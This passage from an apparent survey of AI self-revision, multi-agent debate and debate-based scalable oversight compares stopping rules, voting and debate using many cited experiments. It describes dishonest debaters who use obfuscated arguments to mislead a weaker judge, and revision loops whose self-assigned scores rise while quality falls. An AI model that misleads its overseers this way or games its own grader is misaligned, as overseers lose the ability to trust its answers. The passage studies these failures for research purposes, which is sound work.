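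In the main test, which was deliberately hard, the reviser received each GSM8K problem with numbers or conditions changed, while the verifier read the original. Qwen2.5-3B played both roles. The table compares this test with the ordinary one, in which both roles used the same problem. The last row shows a fallback method that keeps the best version so far.

| Method | Ordinary problems | Altered copy for the reviser |
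|---|---|---|
| No revision | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Five rounds for every answer | 87.5% | 11.6% |
| VRR-Stop | 84.5% | 72.2% |
| Keeping the best version | 81.0% | 74.2% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that VRR-Stop beat five fixed rounds of revision by 60.6 points. That gap reflects the harm of revising from a false premise more than the quality of the stopping rule. VRR-Stop beat leaving the answers unrevised by only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, and on ordinary problems it did slightly worse than five fixed rounds.

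The much simpler policy of revising every answer to the ordinary problems and none to the altered ones would have done about as well, scoring 87.5% and 70.0%. A developer could have chosen it from the starting accuracies and break-even points alone. Starting accuracy on the ordinary problems was 74%, below the break-even of about 95% estimated from the labelled pairs. On the altered problems it was 70%, above the break-even of 29%. A case-by-case rule is more useful when a system receives a mixture of tasks, or when conditions change after the developer has measured the rates.

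Wu and colleagues simulated such a change on 300 problems. They limited first drafts to 256 tokens, which left a lot to repair, and altered the reviser's copy from the third round on. Accuracy rose from 45% to 87% after two rounds, then fell to 12% by the sixth. The experiment shows how quickly a loop can undo its gains if the information it relies on becomes wrong. Because it was designed to produce both the rise and the fall, it does not show how often loops go wrong on their own.

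VRR-Stop can fail badly when the verifier barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In another test with altered problems, Llama-3-8B checked its own answers and accepted 39% of the right ones and 36% of the wrong ones. VRR-Stop estimated from the votes that the model rejected only 8% of right answers, when the true figure was 61%. It therefore treated rejections as strong evidence of error and kept revising, which reduced accuracy from 80.3% to 22.3%. Collecting more votes made the estimate worse, so a developer should check a verifier on labelled answers before relying on it.

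The fallback method scored 79.3% in that test. It keeps the current best version unless a new one gets at least five more of the eight votes, so nothing can replace a version with four or more acceptances. This caution protects right answers from a poor verifier but misses some useful repairs, as the ordinary problems show. Wu and colleagues chose the five-vote margin after trying nine values on the same seven settings they report, so its results may be slightly inflated.

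### Weighing a round against its cost

Even a revision that improves an answer may not be worth paying for. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, worked out when to stop if a reliable program scores every version from 0 to 1 and the system keeps the best one. Another round is worthwhile if

value of a full score × expected rise in score > cost of the round.

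In tests, a round with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about one cent. If raising a program's score from 0 to 1 is worth ten cents, the next round has to raise the score by more than 0.1 on average to be worth running. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cost a quarter of a cent per round, so a rise of 0.025 would cover its cost. If a full score is worth only one cent, a round with Claude Haiku 4.5 can't make a profit, even if it raises the score from 0 to 1.

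Hammar and colleagues found that the expected gain from another round shrinks as the score rises. The score also never falls, because the system keeps the best version, so once another round isn't worth the resources it uses, no later round will be. The best rule is therefore to stop as soon as the score reaches a threshold that is the same for every round. The threshold is higher when quality is worth more or when rounds use fewer resources.

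The rule was tested on EffiBench, a set of programming tasks, with code scored on whether it passed its tests and how much time and memory it used. Three models each worked on 50 tasks for ten rounds to provide data for setting the thresholds. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while cost kept rising at a steady rate. On 50 new tasks, the threshold rule balanced quality and cost better than an adaptive rule from earlier work and fixed limits of one to six rounds. This held for every model and for all four values assigned to quality.

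The calculation assumes that the expected improvement depends only on the current score. A program that has been stuck at 0.4 for six rounds gets the same forecast as one that has just reached 0.4, although its remaining faults are probably harder to fix. The threshold rule would keep revising both until they improved or reached the maximum number of rounds. Stopping after two or three rounds without progress is an obvious addition, but Hammar and colleagues did not test it.

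The rule for unreliable verifiers can also include cost. If a round costs a fraction c of what a right answer is worth, the stopping point falls from r / (r + h) to (r − c) / (r + h). In the earlier example, a cost of 5% lowers it from 0.78 to 0.67, so the revised answer that reached a probability of 0.74 after one acceptance would be good enough to keep.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

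The threshold rule works on EffiBench because running a program gives a fairly trustworthy score. If a model grades its own essay and revises it to address the criticism, the score can improve without the essay getting better. For instance, a grader biased toward confident prose might mark down every qualification, so removing them would raise the score each time but make the essay less accurate. Training against a faulty critic causes the same problem, but here it can happen within one conversation, without changing the model's weights. Wu and colleagues cite two 2024 papers by Pan and colleagues among the earlier work on scores diverging from quality in feedback loops.

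Random variation in the grades can also look like improvement. Suppose six versions of an essay are equally good and each grade varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the six grades will average about 1.3 points above the true value, so a system that keeps the best-scoring version will report progress even if none of the revisions helped. Grading the chosen version again removes this error, but not a bias that affects every grade.

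For answers that are simply right or wrong, the share that a verifier accepts is

accuracy × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance rate.

If the verifier is better than chance and its error rates stay constant, the share of answers it accepts rises and falls with the share that are correct. The two can move in opposite directions only if the error rates change, perhaps because revision makes wrong answers more convincing. With the error rates from the earlier example, the verifier accepts 65% of answers when 70% are correct. If the share that are correct falls to 60% while the false acceptance rate rises from 30% to 60%, it accepts 72%.

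One altered GSM8K problem, which involved a charge for every 10 minutes, shows how this can happen. Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated a total of $75, but as verifier it accepted that answer in only four of eight votes. The revision used 17 minutes instead of 10 and got $40, which received six votes. The cautious fallback would have kept the right answer because it requires a lead of more than two votes to replace it.

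Across 500 altered problems, revision turned a right answer wrong in 55%, and the verifier accepted 24% of these wrong answers by majority vote. In about 13% of all the problems, therefore, revision replaced a right answer with a wrong one that the verifier accepted. The verifier did not accept the other 76% of these wrong answers, so the figures don't show that acceptance rose overall. The errors also came from the alterations to the problems rather than from attempts to please the grader, so they are weak evidence of how often a model that grades its own work goes wrong under normal conditions.

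A developer can check whether later rounds improve the output by saving the first draft and every later version for a sample of tasks. People who don't know the versions' order or scores can then compare them, or a test that played no part in the revisions can score them. If the loop's own scores keep rising after round two but this independent check shows no further improvement, the loop should stop at round two.

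## Several models debating to reach an answer

In a debate, a model can revise its answer using other instances' answers as well as its own first attempt. Another instance may have avoided a mistake or found a better method. But if the instances are copies of one model, their answers provide much less new information than a test result would.

### The protocol and its two ingredients

The protocol of Du and colleagues has four steps.

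1. The software sends the question to each agent separately, and each agent writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. The software sends every agent the full responses of the others and asks for an updated answer.
3. It repeats the second step for a fixed number of rounds, always with the latest responses.
4. It takes the most common answer from the last round.

The prompts call for less argument than the word "debate" suggests. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) prints a prompt adapted from Du and colleagues that presents the other agents' solutions and tells the model to use them "as additional information". The models don't have to attack or defend a position, and an agent can simply copy another's answer.

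In a debate, the agents produce many answers and also respond to one another. A vote over their first answers measures how well the group does without discussion. To compare voting with debate on an equal budget, the vote must include as many answers as the whole debate produces.

### What a vote does on its own

Suppose that nine voters each choose between a right and a wrong answer, independently, and each is right 60% of the time. At least five of them are right with probability

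Σ C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9 − k), summed from k = 5 to k = 9,

which is 73%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives 27%.

A model's average accuracy can hide both effects. For example, a model might be right on 90% of its attempts at half of the questions and 30% at the other half, for an average of 60%. A vote among nine answers raises accuracy to almost 100% on the first half but lowers it to 10% on the second, so overall accuracy falls to 55%. Voting usually does better than this on real tests because wrong answers tend to differ from one another.

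In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) show that, for questions with several possible answers, the chance that a vote is right approaches 100% as voters are added, provided each voter is more likely to choose the right answer than any other. This holds even if the probability of choosing the right answer is well under one half. Their simplest guarantee requires at least K / Δ² votes, where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the right answer's lead over the runner-up. With four options and a lead of 20 percentage points, that is 100 votes, far more than debates use. They also prove a tighter guarantee for small groups.

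### When discussion leaves accuracy unchanged

The better-known result of Choi and colleagues comes from a model of the exchange, in which each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. The agent then reads a round of answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it.

If five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five give the right answer. Adding the five answers to each agent's weights makes them 9 and 6, which still gives a 60% chance. If all five are right, each agent's chance rises to 11/15, or 73%, and if only one is right, it drops to 7/15, or 47%. Over many questions, these gains and losses cancel out. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

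The result depends on the strong assumptions that the agents count answers without using the reasoning behind them, give every answer equal weight, and check nothing. It also assumes that each agent is as likely to be right as the agents it reads are on average, which is true if all the agents are identical and read one another. If any of these assumptions fails, expected accuracy can rise or fall.

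The theorem is about each agent's chance of being right, and the accuracy of the final vote can still fall. If three agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote over their first answers is right 64.8% of the time. Suppose each agent then copies one of the three answers at random. Each is still right 60% of the time, but they are now more likely to be wrong together, and the vote is right only 61.1% of the time.

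If every agent joins the majority instead, each agent's accuracy rises to 64.8%, and the majority vote's accuracy stays at 64.8%. A researcher who compared this debate with a single agent would see a gain of almost five points, but a vote without any discussion would have produced the same gain.

Choi and colleagues also ran debates between five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 62.0% for a single agent, 69.3% after two exchanges of debate and 72.4% for a vote over the five first answers. Debate scored lower than the vote even though it produced three times as many answers. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 73.8% after two exchanges and 76.9% with the vote, but that difference came entirely from one arithmetic test. On the other six benchmarks, it averaged 73.4% with debate and 73.2% with the vote.

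In that arithmetic test, the vote scored 99% and a single agent 81%, but debate fell to 76% after two exchanges and 67% after three. If the agents had influenced each other without a bias towards right or wrong answers, the group should not have scored that far below a single agent. Debate must therefore have made the agents more likely to choose wrong answers, unless the scoring program misread some of the later responses.

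To test how much a bias towards correct answers could help, Choi and colleagues froze each agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five exchanges, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on formal logic questions from 50% to 68%. The method needs the answer key, so this result is only an upper limit. For a version usable without the answer key, they told agents to keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised the average score across seven benchmarks after two exchanges from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote.

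Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. They start from the fact that a majority vote can fail even when some agents are right, and prove, within their own model of debate, that discussion improves correctness compared with a fixed method of combining answers. The two proofs are compatible because they describe different agents. To beat a vote over the same first answers, a debate must persuade the majority to adopt a correct minority's answer more often than it overturns a correct majority. Agents that only count answers cannot do this, but agents that can recognise a sound argument might.

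### Three rounds of debate against nine votes

Ferreira and colleagues ran the most thorough equal-budget comparison. They tested 23 models with public weights, from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and on short biographies of 40 computer scientists. In each debate, three agents each answered once and revised twice, for a total of nine answers. They compared this with a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The table gives average accuracy for the benchmarks and, for the biographies, the share of checkable claims that a reference article supported, as judged by other models.

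| Task | One agent | Nine votes | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 69.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| CommonSenseQA | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% |
| Biographies | 54.6% | 64.6% | 55.6% | 51.8% |

Debate clearly beat a single agent on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonSenseQA. Compared with a vote among nine answers, it tied on GSM8K and MMLU and lost by 2.3 points on CommonSenseQA. Most models already scored at or near 100% on arithmetic, so those results are of little use for comparing the methods.

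Even debate's gain over a single agent may come partly from how the single agent was tested. Its prompt asked it to double-check its answer, which can lead a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Llama-3.2-3B scored 49% on MMLU in debate but only 17% alone. Guessing would score about 25%, so many of the answers it gave alone were probably unreadable or incomplete.

There is no obvious way to vote on a biography, so the researchers pooled the claims from all nine independent drafts and measured what share was accurate. The share was higher than for debated drafts, but pooling leaves the user with nine biographies instead of one.

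Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting because its agents also had to read earlier answers. Both methods wrote about the same amount. If every answer is 500 tokens long, nine answers come to 4,500 tokens under either method. In debate, three agents also read at least three answers each in both of the later rounds, which adds at least 9,000 tokens. Debate also took 1.6 times as long, because each round has to wait for the previous one. Providers often charge less for tokens a model reads than for those it writes, so the difference in price may be smaller than the difference in tokens.

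Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. Ten mixed teams averaged 84.6% accuracy when they voted on their first answers, 87.2% after one exchange, and between 87.0% and 87.5% after two, three or four. On CommonSenseQA, accuracy declined after the first exchange. The weakest teams gained the most from the first exchange, rising from 61.5% to 74.2%, but then lost some of that gain.

Debate improved the agents' answers on balance. They changed wrong answers to right ones in 7.6% of cases and right answers to wrong ones in 4.0%. But agents that drift towards a majority that is usually right will also produce this pattern, and a majority vote gives the same benefit with less computation.

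### Whether the agents should differ

If debate works by cancelling errors, agents that make different mistakes should do better. Ferreira and colleagues tested this in three ways. They first gave voters a range of temperatures instead of a single one, which changed average accuracy by less than half a point.

The next experiment used 80 teams of three models, mixing models from different developers, and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine answers from the same three models. Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%. The gap was almost the same on a second set of questions. Mixed teams overturned a wrong first majority 64% of the time, compared with 43% for identical agents, but voting with more answers was still at least as good overall.

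Mixing models helped even without debate. On knowledge questions, mixed teams of weaker models beat their best member by ten points or more in 19 cases. In those cases, the teams gained an average of 13.5 points by debating, and the same models gained 16.4 by voting instead. Members' ability mattered more than their variety. Teams of three strong models scored 93.7%, while teams of three weak ones scored 75.6%.

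The two exceptions in favour of debate were small. Teams made up only of strong models scored 0.4 points higher when they debated, and one kind of five-agent team scored 2.8 points higher on MMLU. With so many comparisons, either gain could be due to chance. The first would also make sense if stronger models are better at judging one another's arguments, but these small models are not well suited to testing that.

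The last kind of variety was the persona, a character described in the prompt. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 eccentric personas, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles and a pirate captain. For each model, they picked the three that were furthest apart in the model's internal representation. Teams given these personas did worse than debaters without personas.

Teams built from the three most similar personas did even worse, losing 4.3 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on CommonSenseQA, which suggests that the problem isn't different characters failing to understand one another. Playing a character seems to make small models less accurate, and having different characters recovers a little of the loss. The loss was smaller for more capable models.

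Personas that suit the task may do less harm. Choi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B agents roles such as doctor and psychologist for questions on professional medicine, and debate scored 84.2% while a vote scored 82.4%. With a similar set of roles, including a lawyer and an economist, debate scored 80.3% on GSM8K math problems and a vote scored 93.7%.

### Two errors that could have reversed the result

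A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. In a debate, the prompt grows every round, and reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens per turn. When the prompt fills the window, the model has no room to answer, so it returns nothing and the scoring program marks the empty response wrong.

This happened to five of the 23 models. For Qwen3.5-27B in teams of seven, 93% to 100% of the final answers on three tasks were empty. Debate appeared to trail voting by 1.8 points until Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected tests with a larger window, which reduced the difference to 0.06 points. On GPQA, the change raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 24% to 82%.

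The other error favoured debate over voting. On GPQA, debate at first led by 3.2 points across all 23 models. But the software had limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, which often cut off their independent answers before they reached a conclusion. The limit affected debate less because models could build on what their peers had worked out. With the full token allowance, debate scored 54.3% and voting 54.9%.

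Readers of a debate study should therefore check how many answers were empty or truncated under each method. Giving each method the same number of calls does not make the comparison fair if one runs out of tokens before it finishes answering.

### A test in which debate came out ahead

Huang and Caragea (2025), in *MADIAVE*, report that debate outperformed voting and single answers on a different kind of task. Agents looked at a product's photograph and title and chose an attribute that the text did not state, such as the neckline of a dress. Two copies of GPT-4o answered and then revised their answers four times, for ten calls in total. They scored 87.9% on a test of 1,610 products, compared with 86.7% for a vote over ten independent answers and 85.7% for a single answer.

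The 87.9% is probably too high. It matches the score from picking the best round separately for each of the five product categories, which requires knowing the correct answers. In another table, Huang and Caragea report 86.8% for the same two agents after five rounds, although the category scores in that row imply 87.2%. These lower figures reduce the lead over voting to between two and eight products.

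The case for debate is stronger when the debate is shorter. After a single exchange, which takes four calls, the two agents scored 87.4%, about 12 products ahead of the ten-answer vote. That margin is small, and it disappeared when more agents were added. Five agents with one exchange, which also takes ten calls, scored 86.2%.

The task may suit discussion better than arithmetic does. One agent might judge an object's size from the photograph while another notices the dimensions in the title, and either could correct the other by pointing to something both can see. Huang and Caragea offer this explanation but did not test it directly. The largest gain was in the household goods category, where such clues matter, which is consistent with the explanation.

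### A right answer has to be proposed and then chosen

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, set out what a debate must do to beat a vote. At least one agent has to propose the right answer, and the group then has to settle on it even when most agents started elsewhere. They use the term recoverable headroom for the share of questions on which some agent has the right answer but the vote misses it. The result of a debate is then

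gain over the vote = headroom recovered + answers newly found − right votes spoiled.

Suppose four agents vote on 100 questions and get 70 right. On 12 of the other 30, one agent had the right answer. If debate recovers 6 of those 12, finds one right answer that no agent had proposed, and changes 4 of the 70 from right to wrong, the group's score rises to 73. If it changes 8 of the 70 instead, the score falls to 69.

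Suppose two agents fix the faulty program from earlier with `range(n)` and one uses `range(n + 1)`. A majority vote would pick the bug. In a debate, the third agent can persuade the others by showing that `total(5)` returns 10 with their version, but only if they follow the sum instead of going along with the majority.

Discussion also cannot supply evidence that no agent has. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) makes this point about a panel of three GPT-5.5 agents (a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert) that decided whether a claim followed from a fixed set of documents. All three read the same documents, so their roles gave them different attitudes but no new facts. The panel did not consistently help or consistently fail. In the literature that Ferreira and colleagues review, debate succeeds most clearly when one side knows something that the judge does not.

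To get more correct proposals into the debate, Zhao and colleagues made many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights. They then chose four copies that together covered as many practice questions as possible, so that where one was wrong, another was likely to be right. Over five runs, these groups beat ordinary debate by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the model and on whether the selection used the practice answers.

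Ordinary debate also beat a vote over 20 answers in the main test. With Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% and the vote 71.6%. With OLMo-3-7B, debate averaged 60.1% and the vote 58.2%. Most of debate's lead with Qwen3-4B came from 60 questions about moral scenarios, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. On the other seven sets of questions, debate led by 0.8 points with Qwen3-4B and 2.4 points with OLMo-3-7B. The OLMo-3-7B result is harder to dismiss, though several of those sets had only 60 questions.

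Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the discussion itself improved accuracy. They applied the same final selection step, a vote followed by a judging model, to the answers from each round. Applying it to the first answers raised accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5%, while applying it after three exchanges gave 78.5%. The discussion therefore improved accuracy beyond what a better selection step achieved alone, but it also used more answers, so this comparison does not show that discussion works better than further sampling.

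Debate did not always improve a group's accuracy, even when some agents started with correct answers that the group's vote had missed. On one set of mathematics problems, all four groups of OLMo-3-7B agents could have gained 3 to 6 points by adopting such answers, but they scored lower after debating than they had with their initial vote.

### Giving up a right answer under pressure

When only a minority of agents have the right answer, the group can end up with a wrong one because the minority conforms. Conforming means abandoning an answer because others disagree, without having seen a better argument. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) warns that groups built from one model risk amplifying their shared biases and agreeing too early on a wrong solution.

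Huang and Caragea counted how answers changed in their product test. When two copies of GPT-4o debated, the number of changes fell from about 70 in the first exchange to about 20 later on. The first exchange corrected more answers than it spoiled, but each later exchange spoiled more than it corrected. The agents were still moving towards agreement, but by then more often on a wrong answer.

When Phi-3.5-Vision debated with the stronger Llama-3.2-11B, it changed about 800 of its 1,610 answers in the first exchange and corrected about 500. Llama, however, tended to get worse as the debate went on, apparently because it gave too much weight to Phi's poor reasoning. The prompt may have contributed to this, since it instructed each agent to use the others' reasoning "as advice" and reconsider.

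Figures from Zhao and colleagues show the same loss by a different measure. They ran six groups of four agents on 300 questions each. Between the first answers and the fifth exchange, the share of questions on which at least one agent was right fell by 6 to 12 points in every group. In one OLMo-3-7B group, it fell from 70.0% to 59.3%, so right answers disappeared from at least 32 questions. The accuracy of that group's majority vote rose by three points over the same period, so anyone who tracked only the final score would have missed the loss.

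These counts do not prove that social pressure was the cause, because a model that reconsiders alone also changes some of its right answers to wrong ones. A proper test has to keep the question and the first answer fixed and vary only what the peers write.

Zhao and colleagues tested agents on questions for which they had proposed both right and wrong answers. Three short messages supporting the right answer raised average accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. The increase was 56 to 58 percentage points for OLMo-3-7B but only 4 to 14 for Qwen3-4B. Because the messages always supported the right answer, a model that defers to its peers would have gained as much as one that judges well. OLMo-3-7B's large improvement could therefore be a warning sign that it defers to its peers.

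They then removed every stated answer from the peers' reasoning and compared right and wrong arguments of equal length. Both models leaned more towards the right answer after reading the right argument, so they were responding at least partly to its content. They did not test the same series of messages in support of a wrong answer. That test would show how many confident but mistaken peers it takes to outweigh a good argument.

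## Debate as help for a weaker judge

Debate can also help a judge who knows less than the debaters, whether a person or a weaker model. In the training that Irving and colleagues proposed, the judge's verdict is the reward. If the training works, the models learn to open with answers they can defend, and users can use the opening answer without running a debate.

### Why a lie should be hard to defend

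A debater who attacks a false claim can keep narrowing the dispute until the judge can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One model submits a long program, and a second model claims that one function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step, a call to a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can check which version is running without understanding the program.

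Such a debate stays short because it follows only one line of argument instead of covering everything there is to say. Irving and colleagues imagine two agents recommending a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. Alice can't then switch to Hawaii, because dropping Alaska concedes that Bob had a better answer. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the judge's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 74.4% when the dishonest agent did not have to commit to a digit at the start.

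To estimate how much debate could help a judge, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm. Alone, the algorithm can answer only questions whose answers are easy to compute (the class P). If one agent supplies an answer with a proof, the algorithm can handle any question whose proof is easy to check (NP). With two opposing agents and enough turns, it can handle any question a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes (PSPACE).

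Counting prime numbers shows how an opponent helps the judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. If she says 95 and 74, her opponent Bob points to the upper half, which contains 73. She then has to split that half, and so on. After about ten splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range of a million numbers would take only about twenty splits.

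This result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistake at the end. Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy for debates between real models.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob won the dispute about primes because he knew which half was wrong. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater splits an easy question into parts so hard that the opponent can't find the false one. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims that x is itself prime. Both debaters can quickly test whether x has factors, but the test doesn't reveal what they are. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but to find it he would have to factor x, and a common encryption system relies on how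 difficult that is. If he challenges the wrong range, Alice's claim holds up and she wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each part. Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice then picks one part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that part. If she is right, she earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error. The protocol checks Bob's probability for a claim against his probabilities for its parts at each level, and against a human judgement at the last level.

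In the example, Bob can say that exactly one range contains a factor and give each range a 10% chance of containing it. The range Alice picks probably contains no factor, so Bob's figure is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range into ten and still cannot tell where a factor might be, his error shrinks to one point. She gains very little, and Bob's estimate that x is not prime stands.

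Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with a limited amount of extra computation, can win on average against a dishonest prover. That limit rises steeply with q, the number of parts in each split, because it includes a factor of 2^(3q). For ten parts, the factor is about a billion, so a practical version would need either very few parts or a method that needs less computation.

This protection also makes it harder for honest provers to win, since Bob can give low probabilities to the parts of a sound argument too. Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, which means that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a small number. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it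 works, the claim that most studies favour it has a ρ of 4, so a 1% doubt about each study leaves at most a 4% doubt about the claim. A proof with 100 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

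The reward for honesty may also be very small. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, while the reward from the last round alone can be up to 1. Such a small reward could make training difficult. The protocol dates from 2025, and three of the current authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

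### Consultancy and the hidden text

Researchers measure what the opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. In some experiments, they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusts the consultant then scores 50% on two-option questions, so debate may look good because the baseline is poor. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it prefers, which makes the comparison fairer.

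The judge also has to be weaker than the debaters in some way. Irving and colleagues suggested using debaters who know more than the judge as a substitute for debaters who think better. Khan, Hughes and colleagues did this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Debate helped both human and model judges, and more persuasive debaters helped further. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), added mathematics, coding and logic tasks, where the judge saw the same problem as the debaters. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks.

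*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) concludes that some of the earlier gains from debate came from debaters fetching evidence for the judge. This is useful when the judge lacks the evidence, but we can learn little from those gains about whether debate helps a judge assess an argument it can already see in full.

### A critic for a judge who can see everything

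Elasky and colleagues tested that case directly. A proposer wrote an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and both then argued for two rounds. A weaker judge saw the whole problem and the answer, and decided whether the answer was right. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

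They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If three quarters of the answers are right, a judge that approves every answer is 75% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 43%. The table shows the gain from debate over open consultancy, and how often the judge checked the answer for itself in the cases it judged correctly.

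| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

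The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two results are not. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash approved a wrong answer in 18.3% of all cases after consultancy and 8.3% after debate. In training, approving a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a correct one because it rewards bad work.

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was about as accurate as the judge working alone, and the judge checked less once it had a critic to rely on.

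One contest problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, traced the sample inputs and approved a faulty program. With a critic, it learned that the total can never be below 2n − 1, while the program rejected only totals below n. The judge then worked through a tree with three nodes, found that its total was 5 when the input had asked for less, and rejected the program. On another problem, the critic gave gpt-oss-20B an equally useful objection, that the program failed for n = 0. gpt-oss-20B wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for that case and approved it with 99% confidence.

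The two conditions are plausible, but the experiment covered only five pairings, and the same two pairings failed to meet both conditions. It therefore can't show whether meeting only one condition would be enough. The figures for checking come from a Claude Opus model that read the transcripts. No human checked its ratings, and one of the judges it rated was Claude Opus 4.5.

The gain also depended on the judge and its instructions. The original prompt instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work out its own test. Elasky and colleagues then tried a simpler prompt and a stronger judge on the same code debates.

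| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0% | 83.9% |

Debate brought every version of the judge to about 84%, so the versions that scored lowest without it gained the most. Changing the prompt alone cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. With the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. Where a better judge is available, using it may achieve most of what debate would. But the simpler prompt lowered every score for gpt-oss-20B, so each judge needs to be tested separately.

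In the three pairings where the judge improved, its score after reading the critic came within 3 points of the critic's own, so adopting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. The reason to keep a separate judge is that the critic might be dishonest, but the critics in these tests were free to give their real opinions. The tests are good evidence that a judge can use help from an honest critic, but they provide little evidence about whether lies are hard to defend.

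### Why one critique was enough

Elasky and colleagues also ran a version in which the judge saw only the answer and the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, its verdicts matched those of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. On the code problems, Qwen3.5-35B as judge scored 84.6% with a single critique and 83.3% with the full debate.

The critic's first statement already contained the critic's verdict and usually something specific for the judge to check, such as the minimum total for the tree. Once the judge had checked it, more argument rarely changed the result. In another setup, two consultants independently wrote and defended their own answers, and neither looked for faults in the other's work. The judge did no better than with one consultant on the larger pair of Qwen models, and 5.6 points worse on the smaller pair.

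A single critique is much cheaper than a full debate. With the Claude models, judging a puzzle cost about $0.76 with one critique and $1.55 with a full debate, not counting the original answer. With the Gemini models, the costs were $0.13 and $0.49. When the critic has no reason to mislead, one critique is the better choice for labelling answers.

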